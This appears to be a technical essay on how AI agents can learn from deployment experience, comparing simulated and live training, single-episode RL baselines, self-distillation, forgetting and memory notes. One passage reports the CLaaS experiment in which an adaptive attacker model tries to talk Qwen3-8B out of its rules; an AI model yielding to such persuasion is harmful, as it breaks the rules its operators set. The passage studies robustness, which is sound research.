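| 0% | 8 | $15.00 |
| 10% | about 13 | $9.60 |
| 20% | about 22 | $5.40 |
| 30% | 50 | $2.40 |
| 40% | 200 | $0.60 |

If a more careful judge reduces wrong verdicts from 30% to 20%, the developer can spend up to $5.40 per session instead of $2.40 before simulation becomes better value.

The $2 loss should include only harm that the learning causes. If the developer only records what its finished product already does, customers lose nothing extra and the total stays at $50. The loss arises when the agent tries unusual methods, or when the developer releases an update with less testing than it otherwise would.

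The example also leaves out the price of the environment. If a developer spends $10,000 on one and uses it for 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs $25 instead of $15. Eight attempts then cost $200, and live learning is cheaper again, even counting the loss to customers. Simulation therefore makes more sense when the developer can reuse the environment for many attempts than when the task involves, for example, one customer's peculiar accounting system. The example also omits the computing cost of the weight updates, which is higher for fifty sessions than for eight of the same length.

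A more serious omission is that the eight simulated attempts are all at the same task, while the fifty live sessions are at different ones. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The variance of the results is then 0.25 across all tasks but only 0.09 among attempts at the same task. Even with perfect verdicts, a developer who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones needs about 2.8 times as many live sessions as simulated attempts to detect the same improvement. A good estimate of each task's difficulty would remove much of this disadvantage. The live sessions also cover fifty things that customers wanted done, while the simulated attempts cover one, and the cost per verdict doesn't reflect this advantage.

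### Experiments on real customers

An agent can learn whether a new method works only by trying it, and on important work a failed trial can be very expensive. Suppose the usual method of moving a payments database fails for 5% of customers and, unknown to the developer, a new method would fail for 15%. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the developer would need to try each method on about 70 customers, and the new method would cause about seven extra failures. If each failure costs $10,000, the experiment costs customers $70,000, whereas 140 simulated attempts at $15 each would cost $2,100 plus the price of a realistic copy of the system. Customers would also have to agree to the trial before anyone knew whether the new method was better or worse.

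Many smaller decisions are safer to experiment with. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But long tasks contain many actions. If irreversible ones were spread evenly, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. They are probably more clustered, so a developer could confine experiments to the steps a user can undo.

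Human supervision makes experiments safer but less informative. Anthropic found that people appear to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. When someone blocks an unusual step, the developer learns that the person disliked it but not whether it would have worked.

For software, an agent could avoid this by trying several solutions in private copies of a project, with the customer's permission, and showing only the best one. This spares the customer the failed experiments, but the developer again pays for the extra attempts.

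### Slow and rare tasks

Running more agents at once produces more results but doesn't bring them any sooner. If each new version of the model has to learn from month-long projects that the previous version completed, ten rounds of improvement take at least ten months.

A simulator can shorten a month-long project only if the agent spends much of the month waiting. If the agent spends 27 days waiting for suppliers to reply, the simulator can skip the waiting so that the agent finishes in three days, but it has to invent the replies and can't skip the agent's work. Malde says some benchmark tasks that are still difficult for models already take 4, 6 or 24 hours, and others take days.

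Processing the results takes time too. Malde calls the current stage of Trajectory's research pseudo-continual learning, because data arrive continuously but the company trains in offline batches and then uploads the model again. A day's wait for the next batch may be most of the delay for a ten-minute task, though it hardly matters for one that takes a month.

More users provide more examples of rare tasks, but only in proportion to how often those tasks occur. Software engineering accounts for almost half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Suppose a certain kind of database failure comes up once in a million turns, and one turn in twenty is usable. A company with 700 million turns a week would see 700 cases, about 35 of them usable. A company a hundredth of that size would see one usable case about every three weeks. In a simulator,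 the developer can cause the failure as often as it likes, but only if somebody has thought of that kind of failure.

### Which tasks favour each source

Live experience is most useful for frequent, low-stakes work whose quality depends on people's reactions, such as drafting emails, answering routine support questions or making small code edits. Mistakes do little harm, feedback comes quickly, and simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Custom work can also suit live experience if the customer agrees to training, because a replica of one company's systems would be used too little to justify the cost of building it.

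Simulation is better for tasks that a developer can reproduce and a program can check, especially if failures are rare or expensive. Database migrations, recovery from outages and long programming projects with good tests fit this description. A migration may take eight hours in a simulator, but it takes time on a customer's system too.

Developers can also use live sessions to decide what to simulate. Feng describes searching batches of session records for recurring mistakes and building training data to correct them. Applied Compute still does much of this by hand. The method needs only enough live cases to identify the mistake, so it suits companies that have too few usable sessions to train on directly. It works less well if the mistake depends on how a particular person responded.

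Neither deployment nor training rollouts provide much experience with Patel's examples of court cases and new businesses. Real cases are often slow and confidential, so a developer may get only a few usable ones a year, and the price of collecting so few hardly matters.

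## Turning one unrepeatable episode into a weight update

A customer's finished project gives the developer one trajectory and possibly one assessment of the result. The usual training algorithm for agents can't learn from a single trajectory because it compares several attempts at the same task.

### Why group comparison needs a reset

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It works like Cursor's simulated training, except that the standard version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

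A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / sd(r).

With only one attempt, the mean equals that attempt's reward, so the numerator is zero whether the agent moved the customer's database perfectly or destroyed it, and the weights don't change.

Having more customers doesn't solve this, because each project is still a group of one. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) rule out GRPO for this reason in their system for training agents during deployment.

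The simplest substitute compares an attempt with attempts at other tasks. REINFORCE++, one of the algorithms that Fallah and colleagues test, does this by normalising rewards across a whole batch. If half of the attempts in a batch succeed, an agent that corrects a typo gets +0.5 before scaling, even though it almost always manages that, and an agent that fails at a very hard recovery gets −0.5, even if it came closer than usual. These errors make each update noisier, but they cancel out over many tasks because the difficulty of a task doesn't depend on what the agent did.

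### A learned estimate of the expected reward

A value function of the kind Sutskever suggests, V(h), is a better baseline because it accounts for task difficulty. The developer trains it on finished episodes to predict the final reward from the history h so far. The advantage of the action at step t is R − V(h_t), the final reward minus the value predicted before the action. A success on a task with an expected success rate of 90% has an advantage of +0.1, while a success at 10% has +0.9. PPO, which predates GRPO, uses a value function and needs only one attempt per task.

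Errors in V make these updates noisier but don't bias them, because V(h_t) is fixed before the agent acts. However, the developer still has to wait for R, and all 2,000 steps of a project share the same R. To avoid both problems, the developer can use the change in the estimate instead:

A_t = V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t).

If the estimated chance that a database migration will succeed rises from 60% to 75% when the agent makes a backup, the backup receives a credit of +0.15, weeks before the customer judges the result. But now errors in the value function V do bias the update. Suppose V was trained on short projects in which detailed progress reports happened to coincide with success. Writing a report might then raise the estimate from 60% to 70%, and training would encourage reports whether or not they help. Such errors are more likely on long tasks, because few have finished and V has little data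 to learn from.

PPO usually blends the two formulas. It adds up the later changes in the estimate, including the final change from the last estimate to the actual verdict, but multiplies a change k steps ahead by λᵏ. With λ at 0.95, a common choice, a verdict 100 steps later counts for only 0.6% of its full value, so the update depends almost entirely on V. With λ at 0.999, a verdict 2,000 steps later still counts for 14%, but much of the noise returns.

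### Episodes from older checkpoints

Single episodes are expensive, so a developer will want to use each one for several updates, which leaves the data even further off-policy. For a whole trajectory, the importance weights that YouTube used for single recommendations have to be multiplied together over all the steps:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ).

Suppose the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight is exactly 1 for any number of steps, but the weights spread out quickly:

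| Steps | Weight of a typical episode | Old episodes needed to match one fresh episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.08 | about 145 |
| 2,000 | 0.00004 | about 440 million |

The last column is the average of w², which measures how much information the uneven weights waste. At 2,000 steps, nearly every episode has a weight close to zero, and the result depends on a few episodes with enormous weights. An agent's step may also contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio, so real weights can spread faster than the table shows.

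PPO avoids the product by using only the ratio ρ for the step or token it is updating, and by limiting it. The objective for each step is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With ε at 0.2, a good step stops pushing the weights once the model has become 20% more likely to take it. This keeps training stable at the price of an incomplete correction, because it ignores whether the current model would have reached that situation at all. If the new version tests its backups on the first day, it will seldom need the emergency repairs that the old version made in the third week, however good they were.

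CLaaS combines this clipping with a replay buffer, a store of recent episodes that the training program reuses. Fallah and colleagues let each episode stay in the buffer for 1, 5, 25 or 50 updates. With REINFORCE++, success rates rose as this number increased to 25, but at 50 updates, training became unstable and the model collapsed.

### Scoring the episode again in hindsight

Self-distillation gets more information out of the episode. The developer shows the model something it didn't know when it acted, such as the user's reply, and has it rescore its trajectory token by token. The model with this extra information is called the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This method doesn't require the user to repeat anything or the teacher to write a better answer.

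Kleine Buening and colleagues use a loss of this form. For a conversation x, an answer y and the user's next message o, let pᵢ(v) = π_θ(v | x, y_{<i}) be the probability that the student gives to token v at position i, and qᵢ(v) = π_θ(v | x, o, y_{<i}) the probability that the teacher gives to it. The loss is

L = Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log(pᵢ(v) / qᵢ(v)),

and the update treats q as fixed. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cheaper approximation that looks only at the token the model actually wrote. Its advantage is

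Aᵢ = log qᵢ(yᵢ) − log pᵢ(yᵢ).

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES and then adds a comma and a sentence, so the user repeats the instruction. With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
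| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 |

The comma gets most of the penalty, because the answer should have ended before it. The word "water" gets much less, because it is a natural continuation after the comma. A single reward of −1 for the whole answer would also have made "YES" less likely.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. The loss above uses the reverse direction, KL(p‖q), which weights each token by the student's probability. This mainly corrects what the student tends to do and lets the student settle on one of several good answers. The forward direction, KL(q‖p), weights each token by the teacher's probability and pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. If stopping were the only alternative to the comma in the example, the reverse divergence at that position would be 0.83 and the forward divergence 0.49.

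*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this family of methods for mathematical problems. Siyan Zhao and colleagues introduced on-policy self-distillation with worked solutions as hints and, according to the review, got their best results from the forward direction. The method needs far fewer generated tokens than GRPO, but each training step took 20.6 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 11.2 for GRPO. Robert and Qader identify the main danger as collapse, in which the model's range of reasoning keeps narrowing.

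A well-informed teacher may also have nothing useful to teach. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the model must write T bits that are all the same. A student that guesses each bit at random succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's recorded attempt and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. The student can't know that bit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, the teacher therefore gives each value a probability of 1/2, as the student already does, and training with the forward divergence changes nothing. A customer's reaction is similarly useless for training if it reveals only a fact that the agent could not have known and won't encounter again.

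### Results on chats, games and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They drew about 50,000 training examples from 14,000 conversations in which the user had replied to an answer, mostly with some sign of how good it was. After training, Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its scores for mathematics, coding, creative writing and general knowledge also improved. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

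These gains came from off-policy data, with answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The logs don't include those models' token probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't calculate importance weights and accepted a biased loss. The users' replies still made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B simply imitated the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%. With a random sample of conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B improved by only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

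The experiment shows that ordinary replies contain a usable training signal, but the same users never got to use the improved model. In separate tests with simulated users, a model that updated after each interaction beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, but it only had to learn a writing style.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) did run repeated rounds in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. A model plays games whose rules it doesn't know, writes down general lessons from its trajectories, and serves as the teacher with those lessons in its context. A copy without the lessons learns to match it, using the reverse divergence. The copy starts from recorded game histories and writes only the next response, so training needs no access to the game. The copy can practise a decision again, but nobody finds out what the new decision would have led to.

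On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 7.5% of the levels. It solved 18.2% with lessons in its context, and 21.4% without them in context after it had been trained on them. Training on raw trajectories instead left it at 7.8%. On Frozen Lake, where the player has to cross a grid without falling into holes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons, but only to 22.7% with a larger model's lessons. The games lasted at most five turns, and a single round used 1,280 or 6,400 of them, far more episodes than most month-long projects could supply.

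CLaaS offers the most direct comparison of the remedies. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 100 scenarios in which it had to obey a set of rules while a second model tried to talk it out of them. The attacker adapted as its target improved. Before training, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of the time. The final rates were:

- 24.1% with past examples in its context and no training;
- 43.9% with REINFORCE++;
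- 49.0% with PPO and its value function;
- 75.2% with self-distillation.

The method is SDPO, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also apply to chats. This version turns the log-ratio into an advantage and so follows the reverse divergence. It tolerated episodes up to 50 updates old. The final rates include scenarios from training, but on scenarios the model had not yet seen, self-distillation averaged 61.2% and PPO 37.6%. Self-distillation received feedback in words, while the other two algorithms received only a number, so the difference reflects richer feedback as well as a better algorithm.

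*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards with self-distillation to train OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. A judge model reads the user's next message and scores the agent's previous answer +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint for the teacher. The loss adds a clipped reward term to a distillation term, which weights the gap between teacher and student by the student's probabilities, as the reverse divergence does. The system limits this gap at every token to keep a strange hint from causing a huge update. It also writes several hints and picks the one that makes the teacher's likely next tokens overlap most with the student's.

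Another language model played three users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. When one model served all three, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn what they liked using rewards and distillation together, compared with 14.1 using rewards alone and 29.7 using distillation alone. Distillation alone did badly partly because many user replies contain no correction. When the combined method compared only the token the model had written at each position, instead of its four most likely tokens, the average rose from 10.3 to 31.0 sessions.

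Two memory stores that kept notes without changing the weights needed about 15 sessions. OpenClaw-RL needed 15.0 sessions when each user had a separate model, so the weight updates were no faster than the notes for a single user. The preferences were also very simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens.

### Hesitation and leaked answers on long tasks

Malde reported in 2026 that when his company tried self-distillation on longer work, with models of around 120 billion parameters and trajectories of 50–100 tool calls, training became unstable. Accuracy fluctuated, results varied more between runs, and the models made mistakes in their tool calls and formatting.

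The first cause he describes is growing hesitation. In a short task, the student stays close to the route the teacher would take. In a long one, it departs from that route, and at every further step the teacher's predictions favour a change of direction. A change of direction naturally begins with a word like "wait", "but" or "maybe", so training makes these words more likely throughout. The model ends up constantly reconsidering its plan and getting little done.

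The second problem is that hints can leak the answer. In one of Malde's examples, the teacher's hint for a mathematics problem reveals that the last three digits are 000, and the reasoning then works backwards from those digits. A student that learns to reason this way skips the calculation it will need when it isn't given the answer. An agent could similarly learn to name the cause of a fault without investigating it.

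Malde describes three remedies:

- Weight each step according to how far teacher and student disagree. If an episode goes wrong early, training concentrates on the first step. If it goes wrong in the middle and recovers, the middle counts for less and the recovery still teaches something.
- Have a language model remove the answer from the hint. "The user's login token has expired" becomes advice to check the logs.
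- Compare a teacher that sees half the hint with one that sees all of it, and soften the update when the full hint pulls the predictions much further from the student's.

He says that with these changes a 120-billion-parameter model outperformed reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks that often take over 100 tool calls. He gives no scores, no details of the reinforcement learning used for comparison, and no formulas for weighting steps or combining hints. His company, Trajectory, sells a platform for this kind of training, and he names Harvey, Decagon and Rogo as early customers. His account of the failures is more convincing than his claim to have overcome them, since a vendor has little reason to invent problems with its own method. Sample code published with the talk uses the forward direction, but Trajectory may have used the other in its experiments.

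### Independent tests with tool-using agents

Other papers report the same drift between teacher and student. *TCOD* (2026) measured a KL divergence that grew from turn to turn as mistakes accumulated in the agent's history. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's tokens along a trajectory, and that longer training didn't help. Both used a separate teacher model instead of a hinted copy of the student, so the problem isn't limited to self-distillation. To reduce the drift, the second paper lets the teacher take some of the turns early in training, while *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets it take turns when the two models' predictions start to diverge. Neither remedy can be applied to a customer's finished project, because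 the hint exists only after the agent has acted.

*Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-distillation with short descriptions of useful skills as hints and the reverse divergence as the loss. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions answered with a search tool fell from 31.7% to 0.0%. Its score on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, rose from 21.9% to 28.1%, but GRPO reached 75.0%. Lu and colleagues then kept GRPO as the main method and added a little distillation, with a gate that gives more weight to tokens the teacher finds more probable than the student does. A token with a log-probability gap of +0.5 gets 92% of the full distillation weight, and one with a gap of −0.5 gets 8%. This raised the ALFWorld score to 84.4%, but it doesn't solve the problem of single episodes because the GRPO part still used eight attempts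 per task.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the most encouraging test with single attempts. It used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which tasks take about ten turns, and a Jensen–Shannon loss, which treats both directions of the divergence equally. A 4-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 27.2%. Training with a teacher that saw a complete successful solution lowered the rate to 22.5%, because it rewarded the student for copying steps that didn't fit its own situation. In the paper's method, HINT, the model reads its finished trajectory and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. At each turn, the teacher sees only that turn's diagnosis. HINT raised the success rate to 34.9% with one attempt per task, while GRPO reached 33.2% with eight attempts per task and about twice the computing time.

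One of their cases shows why the diagnosis helps. An agent invented a customer's name, searched for it and got an error saying that no such user existed. Given only this reply, the teacher concentrated its correction on the invented name. Given the diagnosis as well, it concentrated on the agent's decision to call that search tool instead of asking the customer who they were. Across all turns where the agent called the wrong tool, adding the diagnosis raised the share of the correction that fell on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

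These results support Malde's view that hints should guide the model without giving away the solution. The evidence on hesitation is mixed. HINT shortened the agent's work from 10.5 turns to 9.6, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that training with hints makes reasoning models check and correct themselves less. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that self-distillation on long mathematical reasoning produced longer answers and more uncertain predictions. Whether hesitation increases or decreases probably depends on the hint, since a teacher given the answer has no reason to check it, while one given only the fact that something went wrong has good reason to hesitate.

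Repeated updates are also difficult because the teacher is a version of the model being trained. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that training with a frozen teacher raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each update, the score reached only 34.4%, apparently because the teacher absorbed the student's errors and reinforced them. Replacing the teacher every ten updates and freezing it in between gave 57.5%. Even with a frozen teacher, training on four subjects in succession caused more forgetting than GRPO did.

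Cursor used equally local hints when training Composer 2.5 in simulated rollouts with hundreds of tool calls. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools, and Cursor updated the student for that turn only. Cursor hasn't published figures for how much the hints contributed.

For real projects, the hardest part may be writing the hint. In a sample of 75 diagnoses from HINT, 32% were wrong or useless, even though the tasks took only about ten turns and the model had access to the outcome. One recurring error was blaming the latest turn for an earlier mistake. In a month-long project, a bad choice on the second day may cause a failure in the fourth week, and a hint that attributes the failure to a choice made in the fourth week would train the model on the wrong decision.

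## Where the learning is kept: weights, adapters or written notes

Once a developer knows what an episode teaches, they still have to choose where to store the lesson. Suppose an agent works for a company that releases new software to its Danish site first and waits two hours before releasing it anywhere else, because an old payment system in Denmark fails slowly. The agent doesn't know this and releases a version everywhere at once, and an engineer has to undo it. The lesson could go into the model's weights, an adapter (a small set of added weights), or a note that the agent reads before its next release.

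### How a new lesson damages old ones

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. A model with two weights is enough to show it. Let the score for releasing everywhere at once be

s = w₁ · (this is a release) + w₂ · (the customer is this company),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and let the probability of that action be 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). At first w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0, so the agent releases everywhere at once 88% of the time, which suits most customers. The developer then trains on the Danish episode until this company's score is −2 and the probability is 12%. Both features are present in the episode, so each update changes both weights equally, and training ends with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −2. For every other customer, the probability has fallen from 88% to 50%. The training data included no other customers, so the damage had no effect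 on the training loss.

Setting w₁ to 2 and w₂ to −4 would have worked for everyone. Replay reaches these values by mixing old examples into the new data. Whenever w₁ falls, the examples of ordinary releases push it back up, so the change has to come from w₂. *Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey, describes access to historical data during training as the most reliable remedy. But if a developer trained every day on that day's lessons and all earlier ones, a year of updates would take 183 times as much training as using each day's lessons once. Replaying only a sample of the old examples takes less training, but the developer still has to keep old data, which customers or privacy law may not allow.

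An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA, a popular kind, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side is 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Loading the adapter only for the Danish company leaves other customers unaffected, but the company's own agent may still forget other skills while the adapter is on. The developer also has to train a new adapter for each new base model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that weights specific to each user make serving less efficient, because a server saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights together.

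### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each lesson to a small part of the model. They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, from which the model reads only a few for each token. An update changes only the slots that matter for the new material and seldom matter for anything else. The score of slot i is

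(c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) · log((|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)),

where c(i) counts how often the new batch uses the slot, |B| is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and n(i) is how many of those use it. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 batches. A slot that helps with grammar and appears in all of them scores log(1) = 0, however often the new batch uses it. A slot that accounts for 0.5% of the new batch's lookups and appears in only four reference batches scores 0.005 × log(1,001/5), or about 0.026. Training would change the second slot and leave the first alone.

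Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse updates, which changed at most 500 slots at a time and taught the new facts at least as well. Updating every slot that a batch had used still caused catastrophic forgetting, so it was essential to select which slots to update.

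In 2026, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* extended the method to models pretrained without memory slots. These models learned quickly and forgot little. Training all the weights instead taught them less and severely damaged their performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The Danish rule resembles the facts in these experiments, but neither experiment shows whether the method can teach a large model to carry out a task of several hundred steps.

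### Reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. RL hardly changed scores on unrelated tests, but supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting by the time it reached similar accuracy on the new tasks.

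Forgetting depended on how far the new model's outputs had moved from the original's, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits. In that experiment, a network was trained to classify digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. RL reinforced the correct answers the network was already likely to give, while supervised training used arbitrary correct answers as labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, supervised training caused less forgetting than RL.

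Suppose the agent already stages its releases correctly in 11 attempts out of 100, ten times with a script and once through a web page. RL reinforces both methods, so the agent will probably end up mostly using the script. If the developer instead trains it on recordings of an engineer who always uses the web page, the agent has to switch from the script to a method it rarely uses, which changes its behaviour more than learning to stage releases correctly requires.

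But RL can only reinforce something the agent sometimes does. An agent that never waits two hours after the Danish release can't be rewarded for waiting. Self-distillation can introduce that behaviour through a hint, although it can cause more forgetting than GRPO. Chan's 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, tests another possible remedy for forgetting. If the context helps the model identify which task it faces, training can make more targeted changes to the weights. In the two-weight example, w₂ can absorb the lesson only because the model can identify the customer.

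### Writing, finding and revising notes

Keeping a lesson in a written note avoids damage to the weights, but the note only helps if the agent records the right lesson and finds it again. *Towards Self-Evolving Agents* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MUSE, a system in which one agent does the work and a second checks it. After the failed release, the checking agent would inspect the live sites itself, find the broken Danish payments and write a diagnosis, and the working agent would plan again. When the staged release succeeded, the checking agent would write out the steps as a standard procedure.

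At the end of the whole task, the second agent also records general strategies and tips for using particular tools, then merges duplicates and removes redundant material. Before the next release, the first agent receives the strategies and an index of the procedures, and looks up the full text of any procedure it needs. If it fails to finish a step within 20 actions, it gets another attempt without having to consult the stored procedures, so it can work around one that has become wrong.

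Yang and colleagues tested MUSE on TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with 175 tasks that take about 40 steps on average. MUSE first built its notes by working through 18 of the tasks three times. It then scored 51.8% on the full set using Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 43.2% for the best earlier system, which used Claude 4 Sonnet. The score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Yang and colleagues didn't run the full set without notes, so this comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

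In smaller tests, the notes raised the score from 23.7% to 33.4% on 12 hard tasks that weren't used to write them. On the 18 practice tasks, the first agent alone scored 43.2%. Adding the checker raised this to 55.9%, and adding the notes as well raised it to 64.6%, so the checker helped more than the notes. An adapter can't be moved between unrelated models, but the notes also helped DeepSeek-V3, a different model, which improved from 28.0% to 36.8% on the same 18 tasks.

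Agents can also save a procedure as a reusable skill. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a different system, records how each skill performs and checks skills with unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code). With skills it created itself, it scored 53.4%, compared with 47.5% for Codex and 44.3% for Claude Code under the same conditions. A unit test could catch a release script that no longer runs, but it would not reveal that the company had replaced the payment system and no longer needed the two-hour wait.

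### Adjusting probabilities from stored attempts

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep records of past actions and use them to change the model's choices directly. After each attempt, a language model scores every step. Their system, JitRL, stores the situation s, the action a and the return G, which is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, with later scores counting for less. When a similar situation arises, it retrieves up to about ten records and calculates

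V̂(s) = the average return over all the retrieved records,

Q̂(s, a) = the average return over those in which the agent took action a,

Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s).

It then adds the estimated advantage to the model's logit for each action, which is the score that the model converts into a probability:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + βÂ(s, a).

Suppose the logit is 2 for releasing everywhere and 0 for releasing in Denmark first, so the agent picks Denmark first 12% of the time. Of ten similar records, six show releases everywhere, with an average return of −1, and four show staged releases, with an average return of 1.5. The overall average is 0, so the advantages are −1 and 1.5. Leaving out a step that rescales the advantages, we multiply each one by β, here 2, and add it to the old logit, which gives new logits of 0 and 3. The agent now picks Denmark first 95% of the time, and deleting the ten records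 would return that probability to 12%.

Li and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between high expected advantage and low KL divergence from the original model, where β sets how much change to allow. The rule therefore limits the change in behaviour, much as RL tends to, but leaves the weights unchanged. When an action has no record, the system sometimes assumes its value is above average so that the agent will try it.

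Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each task five times on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Its success rate on the fifth attempt was 51.4% with JitRL, 43.0% with transcripts of its earlier attempts in its context, and 36.3% with no memory. On the website-administration tasks, its average over all five attempts was 39.5% without memory. Putting the retrieved records in the prompt raised this to 48.4%, and using them to change the logits instead raised it to 52.3%, so most of the gain came from having the records.

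Li and colleagues also compared JitRL with WebRL, which trains the weights. In their main comparison, JitRL scored 60.0% and WebRL 46.1%, but the two methods used different base models. When both used the same 70-billion-parameter model and had a separate training period beforehand, WebRL scored 46.1% and JitRL 40.9%, but WebRL cost about $9,900, compared with $200 for JitRL. When both used the same 8-billion-parameter model and had to learn from five attempts at each test task, JitRL scored 33.0% and WebRL 27.3%.

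Results were similar on the text adventure Zork 1. Over 50 games with the same 32-billion-parameter model, JitRL averaged 42.1 points and GRPO 16.2. With its best settings, GRPO reached 40.7, but that took 3,200 games. Records and notes seem to work better when experience is scarce, as it is at a single company, while weight updates can match or beat them when experience is plentiful.

### Summaries compared with the full history

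An agent may do better to keep everything in its context when there is room. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names and formats. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

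To separate learning from general ability, they also gave each system every problem without its earlier experience. The normalised gain is

(score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from scratch and 55 with its experience has a gain of 25%, because it earned 15 of the 60 points it had been missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with the full history in its context. It gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% with a memory product called Mem0, but only 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, at more than three times the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with the full history, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

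Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, or drew too broad a conclusion from the latest problem. Notes can make this worse because they often record the conclusion without the evidence. If an agent writes "always release in Denmark first" without mentioning that the reason is the old payment system, it can't tell that the rule should end when that system is retired.

The sequences contained only tens of problems, so a full history was still practical. For longer jobs, the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* suggests keeping short notes in the context and detailed documentation on disk. If half of a million-token context is free for notes, and an agent adds 1,000 tokens after each of ten tasks a day, the space lasts 50 days, or 500 days if the agent adds only 1,000 tokens a day. The next model can then inherit the notes and compress them.

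### Training a model to use its notes

When notes give poor results, it may be because the model has had little practice at writing and using them. *Evolving-RL* (2026) argues that most note-based systems depend on whatever ability the base model already has, and it jointly trains a model to extract lessons and to apply them. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model on whole sequences of tasks in the same environment, letting it rewrite its note between tasks.

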